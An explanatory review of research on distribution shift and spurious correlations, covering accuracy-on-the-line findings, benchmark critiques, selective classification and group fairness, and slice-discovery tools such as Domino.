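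*Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* goes further and uses the unstable feature in the new domain. A model that uses only stable features labels the new data, and a second model learns from those labels how the unstable feature behaves there. The proof requires the stable and unstable features to be independent given the correct label, a strong assumption for real photos or text.

### Accuracy on the line

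All these remedies require someone to notice the problem first. Benchmarks such as WILDS ought to help with that, since a model that relies on spurious features should do well on familiar data and badly elsewhere. If some models rely on them more than others, the best models in-distribution might even be the worst out-of-distribution.

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found nearly the opposite. They trained many models on the same data, varying the design, settings and amount of training, and plotted each model's accuracy on familiar data against its accuracy on new data. They tested more than 3,000 models, from nearest neighbors to large neural networks. After a standard rescaling of both axes, the points often fell close to a straight line. On FMoW, the satellite-image task in WILDS, the line accounted for 98.4% of the variance across 162 models. On iWildCam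 the figure was 88.1% for pretrained models but only 53.6% for models trained from scratch. Camelyon17 showed no such pattern. Models with 95% accuracy at the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% at the new one.

Models that were more accurate in distribution also tended to be more accurate on new data. The line relating the two accuracies usually lay below the line of equal accuracy, so the models still lost accuracy on new data. The same correlation would appear if every model relied on the same spurious feature to a similar degree. Miller and colleagues left open whether raising in-distribution accuracy was the best route to robustness.

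They also offered a simple theory. Suppose there are two classes with bell-shaped distributions, and the shift multiplies the distance between their centers by $\alpha$ and their spread by $\gamma$, then moves the centers in a random direction. With many features, linear classifiers satisfy

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{new}}) \approx \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{familiar}}),$$

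where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the rescaling. The derivation requires the random direction to be independent of the model. When a spurious correlation reverses, the data shift in just the direction that the models depend on, so the theory leaves out the case that critics worry about most.

### Are the benchmarks testing the right thing?

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that the straight lines reveal a flaw in the benchmarks. If the spurious correlations in the training data mostly persist in the test data, a model that exploits them gains accuracy on both. An earlier workshop paper from the same line of work, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, gives a condition for a useful test: the spurious correlation must reverse out-of-distribution, or become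 weak enough relative to the noise. Colored MNIST, an artificial dataset discussed in *OoD Bench* (2022), meets this condition because its digits are red or green and the link between color and label flips between training and test.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues prove that accuracy on the line disappears when a shift meets their conditions for exposing reliance on spurious features. They checked datasets from the popular collections WILDS and DomainBed and found that most still showed this pattern. According to Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), an article from the institute that partly funded the work, they advise researchers to favor benchmarks without the pattern and to avoid averaging results across datasets. They also suggest looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that break old correlations.

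The argument explains why ERM is so hard to beat on these benchmarks, but a benchmark without a line isn't necessarily a good one. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy data combined with irrelevant "nuisance" features can be enough to make the correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy negative. There is also disagreement about what a benchmark is for. If most shifts in practice leave spurious correlations in place, a benchmark with a straight line may represent ordinary use quite well, but it would still be a poor test for a hospital worried about the rare shift that reverses one.

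### Looking inside the average

In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked whether the trend holds throughout the test data. Their method, OODSelect, starts with hundreds or thousands of models and a record of which test examples each one gets right. It searches for a subset of those examples, of a chosen size, on which accuracy correlates as negatively as possible with in-distribution accuracy. They used separate sets of models to find the subset and to measure the final correlation.

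| Dataset | Test examples | Largest subset with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| CivilComments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| Terra Incognita (wildlife photos) | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| PACS (photos, paintings and sketches) | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

For the chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 on the full test set and −0.60 on the subset. It stayed positive on random subsets and was near zero on the examples that models most often got wrong, so the method was not just selecting hard cases. The result also held when the search and the final measurement used models with different architectures, although the strength of the correlation changed.

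This is good evidence that a trend can hold overall but fail in large groups of examples. It is less clear whether spurious features are the cause, because on most of the datasets the researchers could not say what the selected examples had in common. The X-ray subset did contain more patients with certain pleural conditions, which affect the lining of the lungs.

The harm is also easy to overstate. In Jarvis's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, an MIT news article, co-author Marzyeh Ghassemi says that the model with the best average can be the worst choice for 6% to 75% of the data in a new setting. A correlation of −0.3 is much weaker than that, and it doesn't measure how many more mistakes a model makes. Suppose model A gets 620 of the 770 X-rays in the subset right and model B gets 610, while on the other 230, A gets 100 right and B gets 180.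 B is worse on 77% of the data, but it gets only 10 fewer X-rays right there, and it gets 70 more right overall.

The two sides also define accuracy on the line differently. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues count any correlation above 0.3, though a correlation of 0.3 accounts for only 9% of the variance. This threshold helps explain why they include Camelyon17 among datasets with the trend, while Miller and colleagues treated it as an exception.

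Vision-language models, which learn from images and text, did not show the reversal when the researchers used them without further training. Their correlations on the selected subsets ranged from 0.62 to 1.00. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues decline to call this robustness because the models had not learned from the benchmark's training set, or may have already seen all of the data.

They also answer the objection that a correlation should not count as spurious if it holds across the full test set. They reply that a social bias, such as an association between gender and occupation, can appear in both the training and test data. A model that exploits it will score well on average and still fail the people who don't fit the pattern.

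### When the right answer itself changes

In 2023 Jiashuo Liu, Tianyu Wang, Peng Cui and Hongseok Namkoong introduced WhyShift, a testbed for tabular data, such as census and medical records. It separates changes in the inputs from changes in the relationship between inputs and answers. For example, the inputs change if a new region has more older workers, and the relationship changes if workers with the same recorded age, job and education earn less there. Across five datasets and 86,000 model configurations, changes in the relationship were the most common, and where they were strong, accuracy on familiar data predicted accuracy on new data poorly.

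*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) nevertheless found a linear trend across its tabular tasks, so the choice of datasets matters. Removing a column won't help if two workers look identical in the data but earn different amounts because of something nobody recorded. The developers then need the missing information or labeled examples from the new region.

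## Abstaining when unsure and finding hidden groups of errors

When developers can't get the missing information or labels, they may still be able to identify which of a model's answers to distrust. The two remaining posts, on abstention and on Domino, describe ways to do this.

A *selective classifier* attaches a confidence to each prediction and answers only if the confidence reaches a chosen threshold. In an example from the Stanford AI Lab post, a model is 70% confident that a chest X-ray shows no disease. The threshold is 80%, so the model abstains and a doctor makes the diagnosis. *Coverage* is the fraction of inputs that get an answer. Raising the threshold lowers coverage but usually makes the remaining answers more accurate on average.

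In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) found that abstaining often doesn't help the worst-off group most, even though that group has more than its share of the errors that the threshold should filter out.

### The missing chest drain

Their main example is the X-ray model that detects chest drains instead of the disease, pleural effusion, which is a build-up of fluid around the lungs. A hospital most needs to find the patients who have the fluid but no drain, because their treatment may not have started. Abstention did not appreciably improve accuracy for these patients. The model can be very confident that a patient without a drain is healthy, and a threshold only removes answers with low confidence.

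The dataset is a little more artificial than the post suggests. Its labels record any support device, not just chest drains. The researchers also selected the training X-rays so that the device label matched the disease label in 90% of them. The result is therefore good evidence of the effect a strong correlation can have, but weaker evidence of what would happen at an ordinary hospital.

### Results on five datasets

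Jones and colleagues trained standard models on five datasets with a known misleading feature. As the models abstained more often, average accuracy rose on all five datasets, but the worst group's accuracy did not.

| Dataset | Task | Misleading feature | Worst-group accuracy as coverage falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Hair color | Gender | Falls |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Background | Rises, then falls |
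| CheXpert-device | Pleural effusion | Support device | Rises, then falls |
| CivilComments | Toxicity | Mention of Christianity | Rises at some coverages, falls at others |
| MultiNLI | How two sentences relate | Negation words | Rises slowly |

On CelebA, the worst group is typically blond men, who appear in 1,387 of the 162,770 training photos. The more confident the model was about someone in the worst group, the more likely it was to be wrong. On the three datasets with mixed results, the worst group's accuracy never rose more than 10 points until coverage was so low that the estimates became unreliable. Even on MultiNLI, where every group's accuracy rose, the gaps grew. At half coverage, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next-worst.

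The researchers also compared each model with a hypothetical classifier that gives the same numbers of right and wrong answers at every threshold, but spreads its abstentions over the groups at random. This classifier should be easy to beat because it does nothing special for the worst group, yet the real models did substantially worse on that group. Results were similar with another common measure of confidence, which is calculated by running the network several times with random parts switched off.

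### Why 50% accuracy matters

The explanation uses the *margin*, which is the model's confidence when it is right and minus its confidence when it is wrong. For two classes, Jones and colleagues define the confidence as

$$\hat c = \tfrac12 \log\frac{\hat p}{1-\hat p},$$

where $\hat p$ is the probability that the model gives its own answer. A coin flip has a confidence of 0, and a probability of 90% has a confidence of about 1.1. At threshold $\tau$, the model is right on examples with a margin of at least $\tau$, wrong on those at or below $-\tau$, and abstains in between. If $F(m)$ is the share of examples with a margin of $m$ or less, the accuracy of the answers is

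$$A(\tau) = \frac{1-F(\tau)}{F(-\tau)+1-F(\tau)}.$$

A distribution is *left-log-concave* if the logarithm of $F$ is concave at values up to the mean, meaning that the proportional growth rate of $F$ never increases over that range. Normal distributions have this property. Jones and colleagues prove that for symmetric left-log-concave distributions, raising the threshold steadily improves accuracy if the model starts with at least 50% of its answers right, and steadily worsens it otherwise.

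The normal case shows why. By symmetry around the mean $\mu$, the share of right answers at threshold $\tau$ equals $F(2\mu-\tau)$, so the ratio of right to wrong answers is

$$\frac{F(2\mu-\tau)}{F(-\tau)}.$$

Raising $\tau$ moves both points to the left, where $F$ shrinks proportionally faster. The wrong answers are further out in the tail and disappear faster if $\mu$ is positive, and the right answers do if $\mu$ is negative.

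Suppose the margins in two groups are normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1. The mean is 1 in the large group and −0.5 in the small one, which makes up a tenth of the data.

| | Large group | Small group | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at threshold 0 | 84% | 31% | 79% |
| Accuracy at threshold 1 | 96% | 18% | 90% |
| Coverage at threshold 1 | 52% | 38% | 51% |

Someone who checked only the last column would conclude that abstention was working well.

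The post states the 50% rule for all left-log-concave distributions, but the proof also assumes symmetry. The paper extends the rule to some skewed distributions, though not to all the cases in the experiments. On Waterbirds and CheXpert-device, the worst group started above 50% accuracy, but its margins had a long tail of confident errors.

The gap can also widen when the worst group's accuracy starts above 50%. Suppose the model is wrong on 40% of the worst group and 5% of everyone else. For the worst group to do as well as it would under the imaginary classifier at every threshold, the density of its margins at zero must be at least eight times that of the other groups, because its error rate is eight times as high. The worst group would therefore need a great many borderline answers. In the researchers' simulations, models rarely met this condition.

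### Making confidence mean the same in every group

The most promising short-term remedy in the post is to train with group DRO, which minimizes the loss of the worst-off group, and then add abstention. The resulting models had similar accuracy across groups, and abstention then improved accuracy on the worst group at about the same rate as for the imaginary classifier. Small gaps remained on Waterbirds and CheXpert-device, and the method still needs group labels. Mislabeled data may explain some of the remaining errors. Jones and colleagues inspected the 20 most confident examples from two MultiNLI groups whose accuracy had dropped and found that 17 had the wrong label.

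A group at MIT and the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab tried to fix the confidence itself. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2021), in *Fair Selective Classification Via Sufficiency*, require the model's learned features $\Phi(X)$ to satisfy

$$Y \perp D \mid \Phi(X),$$

where $Y$ is the right answer and $D$ is a sensitive attribute such as gender. Once the features are known, gender should give no further information about the answer. A model with such features can have confidence scores that mean the same for everyone, so that answers with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time for both men and women. Raising the threshold then removes the least reliable answers in each group, and accuracy rises for both.

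To push the features in this direction, the researchers train a separate classifier on them for each group. They add a penalty when the classifier for a person's own group predicts better than the classifier for a randomly chosen group. This method also requires group labels during training.

Their theorem answers Jones and colleagues less fully than it first appears to, because the groups are different. It covers men, but not blond men. Suppose a model gives 1,000 men a 2% chance of being blond and 50 men a 60% chance, and both figures are exactly right. It classifies 1,010 of the 1,050 men correctly (96%), including 30 of the 50 blond men. If it abstains whenever its confidence is below 70%, it drops the 50 uncertain cases, and accuracy for men rises to 98%. But the only blond men left are 20 whom the model wrongly classifies as not blond, so accuracy for blond men falls from 60% to zero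 even though the confidence scores are perfect.

The MIT team chose to measure the gap in precision between two groups, where precision is the share of positive predictions that are right. In *Fair Selective Classification via Sufficiency*, the new method had a smaller gap than both standard training and group DRO on all four datasets, averaged over coverage. On the X-rays, the gap was 0.031, compared with 0.064 for standard training and 0.080 for group DRO. But on census data, overall accuracy, also averaged over coverage, fell from 0.931 to 0.887.

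*Selective Regression Under Fairness Criteria* (2021) extends the idea to models that predict a number. According to MIT News' *A technique to improve both fairness and accuracy in artificial intelligence*, its methods lowered errors for minority groups on data about medical costs and crime without significantly affecting the overall error rate.

### Who gets no answer

Jones and colleagues measured the accuracy of the answers and left the fairness of coverage to later work. A model could be equally accurate for every group when it answers and still send most members of one group to a slower human process. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) points out that uncertainty tends to be concentrated in under-represented groups, so abstention can add to existing disparities. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) notes that an institution could deliberately abuse a model's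 uncertainty to justify turning away people it would rather not serve.

*Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) proposes abstaining only when the evidence rules out every consistent prediction for a subgroup. When a small subgroup has too little data to decide, the method relies on the broader subgroups that contain it, so the method doesn't abstain on people just because few others resemble them.

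Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta's *The Margin Knows the Background* (November 2026) compared ways of scoring confidence in three vision-language models used without further training. One score was the difference between the model's top two class scores, and another was the top score alone. The researchers set thresholds so that the models answered about 80% of images, then measured how far the share answered in the least-answered group fell below the overall share.

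On Waterbirds, the difference score left coverage gaps of 13 to 22 points. The top score reduced them to between 4 and 6 points, but raised the error rate among the answers by about 2 points. On NICO++, which has photos of 60 kinds of object in six contexts, the top score raised the error rate in the worst context by 5 to 7 points and did little to even out coverage. For one of the three models, it was no better than adding random noise to the difference score, which also evens out coverage by making abstention more arbitrary.

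Sahoo and colleagues also repeated the comparison with Jones's imaginary classifier. With the difference score, the worst group on Waterbirds had clearly more errors than it should in five of six tests, but the worst group on NICO++ did not show a clear excess. The original finding therefore holds for newer models, but perhaps mainly on data with a strong misleading feature. Waterbirds was made by pasting birds onto backgrounds to create such a feature.

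### How Domino searches for errors

Most of these checks and remedies need somebody to name the groups first. Hospital records may not say which X-rays show a chest drain, for example. *Slice discovery* is the automated search for coherent groups, or slices, on which a model does badly. Domino takes a trained model and a labeled validation set, and works in three steps:

1. **Embed.** A network such as CLIP turns each image into a list of numbers, placing images and text with similar meanings close together. For X-rays and brain recordings, the researchers trained similar networks on scans or signals paired with doctors' reports.
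2. **Slice.** A clustering algorithm looks for examples that are close together and also share the same right answer and the same prediction.
3. **Describe.** Domino averages the embeddings in a slice, subtracts the average for the slice's most common class, and returns the phrase closest to the result.

The clustering step fits a mixture of $\bar k$ slices by maximizing

$$\sum_i \log \sum_{j=1}^{\bar k} P(S_j)\,P(z_i\mid S_j)\,P(y_i\mid S_j)^{\gamma}\,P(\hat y_i\mid S_j)^{\gamma},$$

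where $z_i$ is the embedding of example $i$, $y_i$ its right answer and $\hat y_i$ the model's prediction. A large $\gamma$ favors slices with many errors, and a small one favors slices that look alike. Eyuboglu and colleagues set it to 10, fit 25 slices, and keep those where the predictions differ most from the right answers.

Eyuboglu and colleagues used Domino to look for patterns in where a widely used image classifier failed to recognize cars. The classifier had made 155 mistakes on 50,000 images, too many to make sense of easily by eye. The slices they show include car interiors, racecars and police vehicles, along with one whose images seem to have nothing in common.

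### What planted failures can show

Nobody has a complete list of a real model's failures, so it is hard to know which ones a search has missed. The Domino team therefore trained 1,235 classifiers to fail on chosen slices, or groups of similar examples, by making one type of example rare, tying the answer to an irrelevant feature, or adding wrong labels to one type of example. The Stanford AI Lab post reports that Domino found 36% of these slices, which the paper says is 12 percentage points more than earlier methods found. The post also reports that Domino's description exactly matched the slice's name in 35% of settings.

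The word "exactly" somewhat overstates the result, because Eyuboglu and colleagues counted synonyms as matches. They measured matches only on natural images, where the rate was 35% for rare slices and about 40% for the other two kinds. According to the post, embeddings that combine images and text beat other embeddings by at least 9 points. In the paper, they did so by 7 points on X-rays with simulated predictions, and on natural images with trained classifiers they did no better than a good image-only network.

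Of the 1,235 slices, 706 came from a planted correlation. On slices of this kind in natural images, Domino did worse than a simple method that sorts examples by their correct answer and the model's prediction. A developer who suspects a strong spurious correlation might reasonably start with the simple method.

Planting failures lets researchers count misses and compare methods on equal terms. The 36% applies only to planted failures, so it is not an estimate of how many natural failures Domino would find. It could be too low because Domino gets no credit for finding any weaknesses that nobody planted. It could also be too high because the researchers could only plant slices that someone had already labeled, and these may be easier to recognize and name than the ones developers overlook.

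The scoring also doesn't count false alarms. It is based only on the ten highest-ranked examples in the returned slice that best matches the planted one. A tool could return one good slice and nine meaningless ones without losing any points, but a developer would have to investigate all ten slices.

### Testing the tools on people

In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested whether slices lead people to correct conclusions about a model's natural errors. They trained a model to detect objects in everyday photos and planted no failures in it. Fifteen computer science students each saw 12 slices and described where the model seemed to fail. Some slices came from Domino, some came from a rival tool called PlaneSpot, and some were random samples of the model's mistakes.

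The researchers then looked for photos that matched each description. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on those photos was at least 20 points below its accuracy on the object in general. Of the 180 descriptions, 136 had enough matching photos to check.

| Source of the slice | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Domino | 73% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Random mistakes | 35% |

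Only Domino's lead over the random mistakes was statistically significant. That result is encouraging, and arguably more relevant to developers than the 36% figure, since the errors were natural. But about a quarter of the conclusions people drew from Domino's slices were still wrong. The study also tested only Domino's choice of images, because the students wrote the descriptions themselves.

Slices that looked coherent were no more likely to lead to correct descriptions. When at least 15 of the 20 images in a slice matched the student's description, 60% of the descriptions were correct, compared with 61% for the two tools overall. A coherent slice can mislead because it may leave out the images the model got right. Suppose a model detects 480 of 500 giraffes behind fences. A tool that looks for errors might return only the 20 the model missed, and a user would likely conclude that the model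 has trouble with fences, although it detects 96% of the giraffes behind them.

Students also disagreed with each other. The three who looked at each slice all gave equivalent descriptions for only a quarter of the slices from the two tools. Johnson and colleagues recommend testing any hypothesis about a slice on new examples, including ones that might contradict it, before spending money on a fix.

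### Newer slice discovery methods

Researchers have proposed several successors to Domino, but there is no reliable ranking of them. *HiBug2* (2025) reports that the field has no standard evaluation and error slices have no ground truth. Its experiments also suggest that slices are not separate bugs, since fixing one improved the model on others that overlapped with it. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) defines a slice much as the Domino team did, as a group of examples with high average loss and as much coherence as possible. The human study gives some reason to doubt that this definition is enough.

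In *CB-SLICE*, Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) object that Domino's descriptions come from a separate network and may not reflect why the model failed. Their method works on models that first predict concepts, such as "dark skin" or "asymmetry", and make a diagnosis from those concepts alone. It finds the concepts that most influence wrong diagnoses, groups the misdiagnosed cases by their concept scores, and names each group after the concepts that define it.

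Konforti and colleagues report that this recovers well-known biases better than earlier methods. The explanations are closer to how the model actually works, but the method needs a model of this special design, whereas Domino needs only a model's predictions. The method also forms its groups entirely from mistakes, so it could produce a false lead like the giraffes behind fences.

*GH-ESD* (2025), from Apple, includes a check for this. It uses a language model to suggest where a vision system might fail, a vision-language model to find matching examples, and a statistical test to check whether errors follow the suggested pattern. Apple also released a benchmark with slices that experts defined from failures in object detection and segmentation. These slices may be a better guide to natural errors than planted slices.
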